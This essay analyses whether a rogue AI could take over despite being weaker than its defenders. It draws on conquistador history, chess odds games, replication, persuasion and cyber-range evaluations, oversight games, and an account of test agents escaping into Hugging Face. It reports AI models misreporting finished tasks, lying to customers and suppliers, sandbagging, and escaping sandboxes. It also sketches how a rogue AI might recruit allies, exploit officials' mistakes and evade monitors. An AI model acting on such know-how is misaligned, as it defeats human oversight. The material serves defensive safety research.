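In *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argues against a common claim about AI takeover, that a group can't take over the world unless it begins with more power than everyone else combined or grows much faster than everyone else for a while. His counterexamples are three commanders who conquered much larger opponents within a few decades of one another.

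Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. The Aztec Empire had millions of subjects. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532, with an Inca army of tens of thousands camped nearby. Afonso de Albuquerque, who commanded Portugal's forces in the Indian Ocean, usually had about a thousand soldiers. He planned to seize the ports that controlled the region's trade and to shut everyone else out. Kokotajlo argues that moderately better technology, more experience of this kind of war and a good deal of diplomatic cunning were enough for these small forces to win.

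Cortés's cunning mattered most when it won him allies. Tlaxcala, an independent state that the Aztecs had been pressuring for decades, fought him in several battles and then joined him. In 1520, the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed hundreds of them. The survivors fled to Tlaxcala. Aztec envoys offered Tlaxcala an alliance against the Spaniards, which its leaders debated before refusing. If they had accepted, the expedition would probably have ended there. When Cortés besieged Tenochtitlan the next year, he had around 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of native troops. If the allies numbered 75,000, the Spaniards made up about 1% of the army.

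Cortés even recruited the soldiers sent to arrest him. He had exceeded his orders, so the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez after him with a larger force. Cortés surprised the camp at night, captured Narváez and promised the soldiers gold, and most of them joined him.

The obvious objection is that disease helped the Spaniards. Smallpox killed thousands in Tenochtitlan and badly weakened its army before the city fell in 1521, and Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* gives it as much weight as the Spaniards' weapons and strategy. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor, and the civil war between the emperor's sons was ending when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replies that Afonso won without help from disease. That is true, but Afonso captured ports rather than empires, and he had more support from home than the Spaniards did. His attack on Aden in 1513 failed,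 so he never closed the Red Sea route to his competitors.

Historians also dispute that the Spaniards were the main actors. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), attributes the conquest to disease, divisions among native peoples and steel weapons, and finds little exceptional about the commanders. Ross Hassig, who writes on Aztec warfare, treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as largely a war among Mexican peoples in which Tlaxcala used the Spaniards for its own purposes. In his account, the Spaniards were skilled outsiders who made the difference in a contest that was already close.

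Kokotajlo also picked his examples in hindsight, and all of them succeeded. In 1528 Narváez led about 300 men into the interior of Florida with the same sort of weapons as Cortés, and only four survived. Three successes are enough to refute the claim that a small force can never win, but they can't show how often small forces win.

For the ally limit, the conquests suggest that existing quarrels matter more than a recruiter's skill. The Tlaxcalans knew that Cortés was a dangerous foreigner, but they joined him because they hated the Aztecs more. The alliance benefited them for a time, although Cortés later asserted Spanish authority over his allies as well. A rogue AI that offered military help to a government losing a war might not have to hide what it was. This route to allies is more worrying than hiring workers who believe they are employed by a start-up, because such a government would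 help knowingly and would use its army to protect the AI's servers.

Defenders today do have some advantages that the Tlaxcalans lacked. The Tlaxcalans had no way to learn how large Spain was or what Spaniards had done in the Caribbean, while a government can read the literature on AI takeover and ask its own AI whether a rogue AI's offer is a trap. Cortés and Afonso also drew men, ships and gunpowder from homelands that their enemies could not reach, whereas everything a rogue AI uses is within reach of some government.

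### Elo ratings and games at odds

Chess players have long made uneven games fair by playing at odds, where the stronger player starts without a pawn, a knight, a rook or even the queen. Odds games measure how much extra material makes up for a given lead in skill, which is close to what defenders against a rogue AI want to know.

Elo ratings measure the lead. A win counts as one point and a draw as half, and a player's expected score depends only on the difference between the two ratings. FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025), from the International Chess Federation, gives the formula for player A against player B:

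E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 400 points gives the stronger player an expected score of 10/11, or 91%, which is ten points for every one the weaker player scores. This is the toy contest model with g multiplied by ten for every 400 points. A casual player might have a rating of 1,100, a master 2,200 and Magnus Carlsen about 2,850. The best engines are around 3,550. The formula is rough for very large differences, and FIDE adjusted its scale in March 2024 because results had stopped matching it.

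The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), tested how much extra material a weak player needs to beat a superhuman one. With a rating of about 1,100, titotal should beat the engine Stockfish 14 once in 1.3 million games. When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten by avoiding gross blunders and swapping pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine points and a pawn one, titotal began with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30%. Swapping all the bishops and knights left 27 against 18, a lead of 50%, and left Stockfish with few pieces to set traps with.

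titotal did worse with smaller handicaps. When Stockfish played without two bishops, each side won two games. When it played without a rook, titotal lost about 20 games in a row, then drew one, and needed some 30 more to get a win. A rook is worth only one point less than two bishops, but it starts in the corner and does little until late in the game. In the opening, titotal was effectively playing Stockfish with equal forces, and by the time the extra rook could join in, most of the advantage had gone. Much of a government's strength is like that rook. An army, or a datacentre that nobody has assigned to the problem, helps only if it is used before the attacker has caught up.

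Titotal concluded that there is always some imbalance of resources too large for intelligence to overcome, and that people working with a weaker but controllable AI might beat a much more intelligent rogue one. The experiment seemed to support this strongly until stronger players of odds games appeared.

### Engines that learned to play from behind

Stockfish searches for the best move against an opponent who makes no mistakes. When it plays without a queen, every move loses to such an opponent, so its search gives little preference to a trap over a quiet exchange of pieces. The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, another top engine, have since trained versions for odds games. These versions keep the position complicated, avoid exchanges and wait for errors.

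*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) describes one of the improvements. Leela looks ahead by trying out moves for itself and replies for its opponent thousands of times, concentrating more and more on the replies that work best. The longer it searches, the closer the replies it expects come to perfect play. Joshi's method freezes the mix of expected replies, including mistakes, after a set number of trials, while Leela continues to refine its own moves. At queen odds against a fixed opponent, the ordinary search won 35% of games when it examined 800 positions a move and 25% when it examined 20,000. Joshi's version won 58% and 82% respectively. The ordinary search did worse with more positions because it used them to work out how a perfect opponent would beat it.

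The results against people changed quickly. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara beat an early version of Leela 7–3 at knight odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that by that autumn a specially trained version was easily beating the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, even though no grandmaster had previously lost an official match at that speed with an extra knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports a similar defeat for Awonder Liang, a young American grandmaster. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, lost 14–2 at knight odds and then lost again with an extra rook, according to Kaufman in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes the slowest games, which people played for prize money on real boards.

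| Leela starts without | Time for each player | Opponents | Leela's wins, draws and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | Aleksandr Lenderman | 14, 2, 2 |
| A knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Awonder Liang | 6, 4, 0 |
| A rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Hikaru Nakamura | 7, 5, 2 |
| A rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 39, 11, 9 |
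| A rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Players in Jerusalem with an average rating of 2,166 | 18, 8, 5 |

In Jerusalem, Leela scored 22 points from 31 games, or 71%. By the Elo formula, that is a lead of 155 points, so Leela without a rook was playing at about 2,321. In blitz, against much stronger opponents, the same calculation gives 2,909. Leela moved at blitz speed in both settings, so the humans gained nearly 600 points mainly by having longer to think. In a 60-move game, each person in Jerusalem had two hours (90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move), while a blitz player had five minutes (three minutes plus two seconds a move). Liang also did better in slower games. He lost six of the ten fastest and won none, but he won one of the four slower games and drew the other three.

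Time matters at least as much in the contest with a rogue AI. If the AI can force the pace, defenders who must understand and approve each step are playing blitz. Making the AI wait, for example by requiring a two-day delay on large transfers of money or computing power, would turn the contest into slow chess.

Leela has improved beyond some confident predictions. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* reasoned that a pawn is worth about 200 rating points. It concluded that AlphaZero, an engine rated around 3,500, would play at only about 1,500 without its queen, and that any grandmaster should beat it easily. By the end of 2025, a person needed to be near the strength of an International Master, around 2,400, to break even with a queenless Leela in blitz. Grandmasters are still the favourites, but the prediction was too low by nearly 900 points.

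The gap between Leela and Stockfish is bigger still. Titotal's nine wins out of ten imply that Stockfish without a queen was playing at a rating of about 720. Time limits explain part of the difference from Leela's 2,400, but most of it probably comes from training, since the two engines are close in strength in an ordinary game. An AI's score on general tests may be just as poor a guide to how well it can fight from a weak position. An attacker could train for that position, as Leela did using models of how people in general play. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that a future version could study one opponent's past games and aim at that person's habitual mistakes. A rogue AI could similarly study one bank official's emails to find mistakes to exploit.

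### How much skill an extra knight is worth

Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on Leela's odds engines, has estimated how large a rating gap an extra knight offsets at various levels. Titotal quotes his older figures for human players, in untimed but fairly quick games. The last row combines his recent estimate that Leela, starting without a knight, breaks even against a player rated 2,600 in slow chess with an assumed normal rating of 3,550 for Leela.

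| Stronger player | Weaker player, with an extra knight | Difference | Points ratio without the knight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 900 | 200 | 3 to 1 |
| 1,400 | 1,100 | 300 | 6 to 1 |
| 1,800 | 1,400 | 400 | 10 to 1 |
| 2,400 | 1,800 | 600 | 32 to 1 |
| 3,550 | 2,600 | 950 | 237 to 1 |

A knight is worth far more to a strong player than to a weak one. Kaufman puts it at perhaps 50 points for an average eight-year-old, who will soon blunder it away. Titotal's father, a strong club player, used to start without a queen and still beat titotal as a child, but Stockfish could not do this against titotal as an adult. The skill advantage needed to overcome the same material deficit therefore grows as the defender gets better at using the extra material, so raising both sides' ability by the same amount helps the side with more material.

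This is because Leela, however skilled, can win without one of its knights only if its opponent makes mistakes. Nobody has solved chess, but no expert doubts that the side with an extra knight would win with perfect play. In the Jerusalem games, Leela needed few mistakes. By the computer's measure of accuracy, where 100% is perfect, nobody who scored below 97% beat Leela, and some people lost with 92%.

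If survival is enough, though, defenders may need only the equivalent of a draw. In Jerusalem the humans won only five of the 31 games but avoided defeat in 13, and Leela often allows a draw by repetition when it is still far behind. An attacker that knew defenders could settle for a draw would try harder than Leela does to avoid one.

### Where the advantage runs out

Skill eventually stops making up for missing pieces. A lone king cannot give checkmate, so even a perfect engine couldn't win with one. The practical limit comes well before that. In the discussion under *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a near-beginner who had played about 15 ordinary games described beating Leela within about 40 minutes when it started without its bishops and knights. Once Leela had only a few pieces left, the player could check every reply for danger. Defenders can likewise reduce an attacker's options, which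 may work better than trying to predict which one it will choose.

People still disagree about how large a handicap chess engines can overcome against the best humans. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong player to come out ahead when Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight. At three minutes with no added time, or an equivalent speed, Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games. The organisers then allowed one extra second a move, and after several days the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong won the prize with a score of 20–14. No other player managed an even score. In *What is the biggest odds that engines will be able to beat*, Blass guessed in 2025 that engines would never beat the very best humans at slow chess after giving up a full knight, while members of the Leela team expected engines to win one day even after giving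 up a rook. Sceptics have been wrong about Leela before, but mostly about fast games.

Blass also expected people to improve with practice, so that anyone who drew one match would win the rematch. Xiong's experience fits this. He had a losing score on his first day and said that many earlier games against a queenless Leela had helped him. Defenders may not get a rematch after a takeover, so they would have to practice beforehand.

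Online scores probably overstate Leela's strength somewhat. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* notes that people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while those who lose keep trying, and that many people copy Leela's speed and play too fast. The prize money in Jerusalem made careless play less likely, but Leela still did remarkably well there.

### What a chess game leaves out

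Readers of titotal's post objected that a clever attacker wouldn't agree to start without a queen. It would keep quiet until it had one, and the defenders wouldn't know they were playing until they were about to lose. One reader thought armies would fight a rogue AI in very few cases, because defenders who caught it inside the laboratory could turn it off, and an AI that had escaped would already have hidden copies of itself and gained allies.

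The most serious weakness of the chess analogy is that both players see the whole board, and neither can add pieces before the game or win over the opponent's pieces. Cortés won largely by recruiting local allies, which chess doesn't allow. A rogue AI doesn't have complete freedom over when to act, though, because waiting has disadvantages and an AI that expects an early shutdown may have to act from a weak position. Defenders can also force it to act early by searching for it.

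The odds games are also unfair to the defenders because the humans played alone, while lawful defenders would have engines of their own. A grandmaster with an extra rook and even a ten-year-old engine to consult would play at a level where the rook is worth far more than it was to anyone in Jerusalem, and would very rarely make the errors that Leela relies on to win. In the discussion that Blass started, somebody asked whether anyone had tried Fritz 5.32, an engine from the 1990s, against Stockfish at knight odds with plenty of time. That match would be closer to the defenders' real situation than any that the grandmasters played.

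## Tests of AI systems against the limits and against AI defenders

Computer security researchers now run tests in which one AI attacks a network while another defends it. In a few of these tests, the defender is the weaker AI. Such tests are still rare. Most tests of what a rogue AI could do have no defender, so they measure the AI's skill but not how much opponents would limit it.

### Copying weights, getting machines and keeping them

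AISI's *RepliBench*, published in 2025, divides autonomous replication into four abilities. An AI has to obtain a copy of its own weights, acquire money or computing power, install working copies on new machines, and keep hold of those machines while people try to regain control. AISI tested seven models on 20 families of tasks that measure these abilities. The best model scored above 50% on 15 families, and on the hardest versions of nine.

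A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. This criterion suits an unwatched attacker, which can fail and try again. If the attempts are independent, an AI with a 6.7% chance of success on each try has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. If defenders catch the AI after its first failure, its chance of success is 6.7%.

All the models failed the bank identity check. The next hardest tasks were stealing weights protected by realistic security and building agents that would keep running. The models may have failed some tasks because they were reluctant to do them. Models reported finishing tasks they had never started, refused to continue after noticing that the setting was artificial, or skipped steps that looked unethical. A rogue AI might be less likely to hold back in these ways, so the scores may understate what the same model could do if it fully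 attempted the tasks.

Scores have risen steeply with general ability. On 11 of the 20 families, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The leading models were still best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing copies of themselves and keeping control of machines. AISI cautions that the tasks are simplified and that a real attempt would have to complete several in a row without anyone noticing.

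That last condition matters more as models improve. Suppose an AI has a 60% chance of completing each of four stages, and so a 13% chance (0.6⁴) of completing them all. If somebody also has a 10% chance of noticing and stopping it at each stage, the figure drops to 8.5%, so the watchers make little difference. Only being noticed can stop an AI that never fails through lack of skill. It would get through 100% of the time with nobody watching, but only 66% of the time (0.9⁴) with the same watchers.

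AISI has also tested sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test to conceal an ability. Models can do it when told to. With small models, detectors that read a model's internal activity worked well on easy and hard tasks alike, while monitors that read only its written output got worse as the tasks got harder. AISI suggests that models make more genuine mistakes on hard tasks, which monitors can confuse with deliberate ones. Both methods became less accurate when a larger model worked on a longer task with outside tools. When it published these results, AISI had no evidence of a model sandbagging or trying to copy itself without being asked.

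### Spreading by breaking into other machines

RepliBench tests the steps separately. In May 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested them in sequence. It told AI agents to copy themselves onto another computer that had one of four common kinds of security flaw. An agent had to find the flaw, use it to obtain passwords, and start a working copy of a model on the new machine, along with the software and instructions that made the model an agent. The copy could then attack another machine.

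| Attacking model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% |

The two Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, are open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters and run them. The newer one did better with less than a quarter of the parameters. The best success rate rose from 6% to 81% in a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* (2026), so this ability also improves quickly from one generation of models to the next.

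However, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 installed Qwen rather than copies of themselves, because their own weights were on their companies' servers. An outbreak that began with Opus would continue with copies of Qwen, which would probably succeed about as often as Qwen did in the table.

Whether the copies spread would also depend on how quickly defenders removed them. The average number of new copies each one makes is its success rate multiplied by the number of attempts it makes before it is shut down. With two attempts each, copies that succeed 33% of the time make an average of 0.66 new copies and die out, while copies that succeed 81% of the time make 1.62 and spread. If defenders removed every copy after one attempt, the copies would die out even with an 81% success rate.

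Palisade's targets had no such defenders, and their owners could easily have patched the flaws. The website Live in the Future points out that a real rogue agent would also have to find vulnerable machines by itself, work out which ones had enough computing power, and get past software that looks for intruders. In Palisade's public simulator, Opus 4.6 makes 13,000 copies in 12 hours, doubling every 53 minutes, but Palisade presents this as a theoretical maximum. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes outside experts who were more worried about criminals using such agents than about agents escaping human control.

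In October 2026, two Anthropic researchers estimated in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) that small models may be only months from being able to spread through household devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware the researchers tried. According to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests that left out some of the security steps. Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. If they kept improving at their past rate, they would match GLM-5.2's result by the end of 2026.

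Nobody could switch off such an outbreak at a central point, so the rogue AI would depend less on infrastructure that a few companies control. But the copies would be slow and not very capable. Suppose, for illustration, that a television box processes one token a second. Matching the speed of the 160 scattered chips in Hjalmar Wijk's calculation would take 15,000 boxes, and they would be running a model less than a thousandth of the size. Zhou and Freeman expect such copies to take days to double. If they doubled every three days, one copy would need about six weeks to become 15,000. In that time the makers of the boxes could send out a software update, though makers of very cheap boxes often don't.

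### Earning a living

In RepliBench, models had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, from February 2025, tested honest work instead, using more than 1,400 real freelance programming jobs for which clients had paid $1 million in total. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model tested, did work worth about $400,000. At a dollar an hour for each chip, that would rent about 45 chips for a year, and models have improved greatly since. But the test had no competing bidders to drive down the price, and no clients asking who was doing the work.

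Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run, has a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a year. In February 2026 Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000, well ahead of earlier models. It made a little of that money dishonestly. It told a customer that a refund was on its way and never paid it, and it lied to suppliers to get better prices.

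Real customers were harder to handle than simulated ones. Late in 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic installed a vending machine run by Claude in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*. The journalists talked Claude into dropping its prices to zero and giving away its stock, including a PlayStation, and the business ended up more than $1,000 in debt. The newsroom machine ran on an older Claude model than the simulation did, so the results aren't strictly comparable. But much of the difference is probably because the journalists, unlike the simulated customers, were trying to make the business fail.

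### Winning people over

The experiments on persuasion are much larger. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg of AISI and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political questions with 19 models. On average, a conversation moved people's opinions by about nine points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers combined everything that made a model more persuasive, the shift was about 16 points. Around two fifths of the effect remained a month later.

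General ability helped only a little, with a tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model adding about 1.6 points. Training a model specifically to persuade, or telling it to fill its messages with facts and evidence, made a larger difference but also made its claims less accurate. In Leela's odds games, too, special training for the task mattered more than overall strength. A test of a general-purpose model may therefore be a poor guide to a model that somebody, or the model itself, has tuned to recruit people.

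Changing someone's opinion about taxes is also very different from getting them to act. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues came closer to testing action in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), an experiment with 1,242 people. Participants earned money for correct answers in a quiz while either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them towards a particular answer. They chose the answer Claude argued for about eight percentage points more often than the one human persuaders argued for, though the humans earned bonuses for success. When the persuader argued for wrong answers, Claude lowered participants' accuracy by about 15 percentage points and the humans lowered it by about eight.

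Participants lost money when they followed bad advice, so this result counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would have little advantage over trained persuaders. It doesn't refute the prediction, because the human persuaders were ordinary members of the public and only a few dollars were at stake. A rogue AI would have to persuade somebody to open a bank account for it, or to keep a server in their garage for a year, and to continue even after the police had contacted them.

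In both experiments, the participants had no AI of their own to consult, and no one warned others about the persuader. The experiments therefore don't test Vitalik Buterin's proposal to give each person a loyal AI.

### Equal sides, and the cost of keeping services running

Researchers have given both sides an AI in hacking, but not in persuasion. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran 23 matches on a training site for hackers (*Cybersecurity AI*, 2025). Each team had one copy of Claude Sonnet 4 attacking and another defending. The teams received identical machines with unknown flaws and had 15 minutes to break into the other team's machine while protecting their own. Defenders had full control of their team's machine, while attackers started with only the network address of their target.

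The 23 matches gave 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defence. Defenders patched at least one flaw in 25 of their attempts (54%), while attackers got in 13 times (28%). Stricter scoring removed the defenders' lead. If a patch counts only when every service on the machine stayed up throughout, defenders succeeded 11 times (24%). If the attackers must also never have got in, defenders succeeded seven times (15%). Neither figure differs significantly from the attackers' 28%. Defenders often caused the outages themselves, for example by changing login settings unrelated to the flaw.

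The requirement to keep services running resembles the rules that bind a lawful defender, since a hospital can't protect its computers by breaking them. Defenders patched flaws on 25 machines, but only 11 of those kept full service. Counting all 14 failures as losses from patching gives a restraint cost of 56%, close to the half that the toy contest model assumed. But in the match results, only 14 of the 21 machines whose defenders patched no flaw kept full service. At that rate, about 17 of the 25 patched machines would have kept full service if patching had done no harm. Measured against 17 instead of 25, the restraint cost is about a third.

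Even this comparison is only a proxy, because Balassone and colleagues scored the same matches in several ways and never ran a separate set in which defenders were free to ignore the service. Such defenders might have behaved differently, perhaps by shutting down everything the attacker could reach. With so few matches, the real difference between the attackers and the defenders who kept the service running could be anything from 14 points in the defenders' favour to 22 in the attackers'.

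The original lead was also less impressive than it looks, because patching one flaw doesn't make a machine safe. Attackers got into eight of the 25 machines with a patch (32%) and five of the 21 without one (24%). Patching probably didn't cause the higher rate. Some defenders may have patched the flaw after the attacker was already inside, and a machine with an obvious flaw is easier both to attack and to patch. Attackers failed to get into the other 33 of the 46 machines, but every machine had a defender, so the matches can't show how many would have been broken into without one.

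### The same networks with and without a defender

Larger tests use a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising attacks. AISI has two, one requiring 32 steps to take over a company's network and the other requiring seven to attack an industrial control system. AISI reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the company attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial attack in three of ten, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company attack in three of ten. According to The Decoder, later models routinely come close to completing the company attack, and open-weight models are about seven months behind the best closed ones on these ranges. A rogue AI built on an open-weight model would therefore start out behind defenders using the best closed models.

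*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the same two ranges. Each tenfold increase in the computing a model could use during an attack improved its performance by roughly the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. So a rogue AI that can use only a hundredth as much computing power per task as its opponents gets poorer work from each copy of its model, in addition to having fewer copies. In the toy model, this means that a small s lowers g.

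AISI points out that these ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and that an attacker faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. Adding defenders greatly changes the results. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks with and without an AI defender on the network.

| Network | Attacker's result with no defender | Attacker's result against an AI defender |
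|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | All targets captured | None captured |
| 30 machines | All targets captured | None captured |
| Military intelligence exercise | 16 of 16 machines taken | None taken |
| Company exercise | 11 of 13 machines taken | About 6 of 13 taken, at a third of the speed |

The defenders started at the same time as the attacker, so they had no head start, but they did have the advantages of owning the network. The researchers tried placing one AI at a bottleneck in the network, placing one on every machine, and giving a single AI full control of every machine at once, which an intruder has to gain one machine at a time.

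The table somewhat overstates how well the defenders did. For the 6- and 30-machine networks, it gives the result of whichever arrangement worked best, but a real defender would have to choose one in advance. The main scores also counted only the targets and machines that the attacker captured, so they wouldn't penalise a defender for keeping an intruder out by breaking its own services, as Claude Sonnet 4 often did. Alias Robotics, the company behind both this study and the earlier matches, makes the agent software it tested.

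Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also tested a weaker defender, their alias2-mini, a small model that an organisation can run on its own computers. It was nearly useless as an attacker, capturing nothing on the networks in the table's first two rows and one of 27 targets on a harder one. As a defender on those simulated networks, it did as well as Opus 4.6 and finished its first round of protective changes in three to five minutes, compared with four to 15 for the larger model. Blocking known routes into a tidy network seems to take far less ability than finding a way through one.

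In the company exercise, by contrast, the attacker took 11 of the 13 machines when the small model defended them, the same number as when there was no defender. The small model detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did and removed malicious software that Opus had left in place. But it never replaced the passwords on the network, and it locked itself out of machines it was meant to guard.

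This result is the closest these tests come to measuring the effect of the capability gap. The same weaker defender matched the stronger one where routine precautions were enough, but was no help where it had to judge what the intruder would do next. The effect of the gap therefore varies even within computer security. The small model also failed despite seeing the attack first, which suggests that being able to search bank records and network logs will help lawful defenders win only if they know what to do with what they find.

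### Weaker guards against stronger opponents

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated a guard's chances against an opponent rated 400 points higher in general ability. They had language models of varying ability play four games in which the guard tries to stop its opponent from deceiving it or escaping. They measured general ability by the models' Elo ratings on a public leaderboard, where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one.

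| Game | What the stronger side tries to do | Weaker side's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Convince a judge of a wrong answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Hide among five villagers and eliminate them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Slip a hidden fault into a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

If general ability carried over perfectly into these games, and neither side had a built-in advantage, the Elo formula would give the weaker side a 9% chance of winning each one. The results in three of the four games are close to that. The weak judge in Debate succeeds much more often, but only about as often as it would by tossing a coin, so it gains almost nothing by listening.

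The games differ more in what happens when both sides improve. In Mafia, the villagers gain more from extra ability than the player hiding among them. In Debate and Wargames, the guards perform better as general ability rises, while their opponents' performance barely changes. This is unsurprising for the debaters, since each faces an equally able opponent arguing the other side. The Debate result lends some support to Buterin's idea of giving everyone an AI that argues back.

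In Backdoor Code, by contrast, attackers gain more from capability than defenders do. More capable models were more likely to write a hidden fault that worked, but their working faults were no harder to spot than those of weaker models. This is what one would expect if other actors limit how well an AI can hide.

Engels and colleagues extrapolated these percentages by fitting lines to the results and assuming that the lines continue. They also let the guard use a chain of helpers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. The chain works only if every check succeeds, and the percentages are for the best length of chain. In the games that the models played, even the strongest attackers in Backdoor Code won barely more than half the time against the weakest guards, so the guards did far better than 10%.

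Wargames is the least convincing of the four, although its subject is closest to a rogue AI. A third language model decided what happened in each simulated month and, at the end, whether the AI had escaped. Its decision that an AI had persuaded a scientist to let it past is weak evidence that a real scientist would do so. The models tended to try the same few strategies whatever their ability, which may be why the stronger ones did no better at escaping.

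### Longer campaigns, real institutions and stronger attackers

None of these contests lasted long. The matches between copies of Claude took 15 minutes, and the attacks on the 6- and 30-machine networks stopped after an hour. A defender with a 1% chance of losing control of its network in any given hour would survive 99% of one-hour tests, but it would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through a 720-hour month. The attacker's risk also grows with time, because every hour gives somebody another chance to find it. A short test can't show which of these risks grows faster, and the outcome of a hypothetical month on the run depends mostly on that.

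The defenders in these tests also needed nobody's permission to act. They could disconnect a machine without checking who owned it or who would lose money. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' attacker took complete control of one small undefended network in 77 minutes. Even a highly capable defender would have acted nearly three hours too late if it had to wait four hours for permission.

Most tests also leave out ordinary users, whose activity makes a real intruder hard to spot. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) added simulated users whose harmless activity the defenders had to tell apart from the attack. It also gave five people with experience of reading security logs the same job as its automated defenders. Five is a very small sample, and these people could see the network only through a dashboard and respond only by choosing from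 a list of preset actions on a web form. A real security team has other options, such as phoning the person whose account shows strange activity.

An attacker far above human level is the hardest thing to test. When both sides run the same model, as in the Claude matches, the result shows only which side has the advantage when their capabilities are equal. Researchers can create a capability gap by weakening the defender, as the trial of alias2-mini did. But a weak defender facing an ordinary attacker loses to methods experts already understand, on a network whose builders planted the flaws. An attacker far more capable than any expert might exploit a flaw the builders never thought of, or ignore the network and manipulate the people who run it.

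## Incidents in which AI attackers met defenders with AI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face defended itself partly with AI, though the commercial models it tried first refused to help. This contest happened by accident and lasted much longer than any of the tests described above.

### Four and a half days in July

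OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model, which only a few of its researchers used, could attack software. Each agent had to exploit a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The agents had no direct access to the internet, but they could install software through an internal service called Artifactory. In early July OpenAI discovered that earlier agents had taken control of that service. It rebuilt the service, closed the route they had used and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day agents had found another way through the service and were on the internet again, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

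On Friday 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face login tokens that users had accidentally exposed. Hugging Face's servers automatically process the datasets that users upload, and on Saturday the agents uploaded datasets that exploited two flaws in this process. One flaw let them read a server's files, including passwords, and the other let them run commands on it. Less than 13 hours after running their first command, the agents had administrator-level control in several of the company's clusters (groups of linked servers). An ordinary setup error helped them greatly because it had given one shared account full rights over several clusters, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

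Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to the company's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). About 44% of them occurred on the Saturday, or roughly one every 11 seconds.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits AI with catching the intrusion. A language model separated serious security alerts from daily noise, and the links between the serious ones exposed the break-in. The company published a fuller timeline on 27 July. According to noze's summary of it, several security systems raised alerts, but the company neither gave them enough priority nor connected them during the attack. Both accounts can be true if the alerts were connected late. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a person within minutes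 on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend was part of the problem.

The company cut the agents off on Monday 13 July, about 45 hours after they first ran a command on its servers. The AI attacker on the small, undefended test network had needed 77 minutes.

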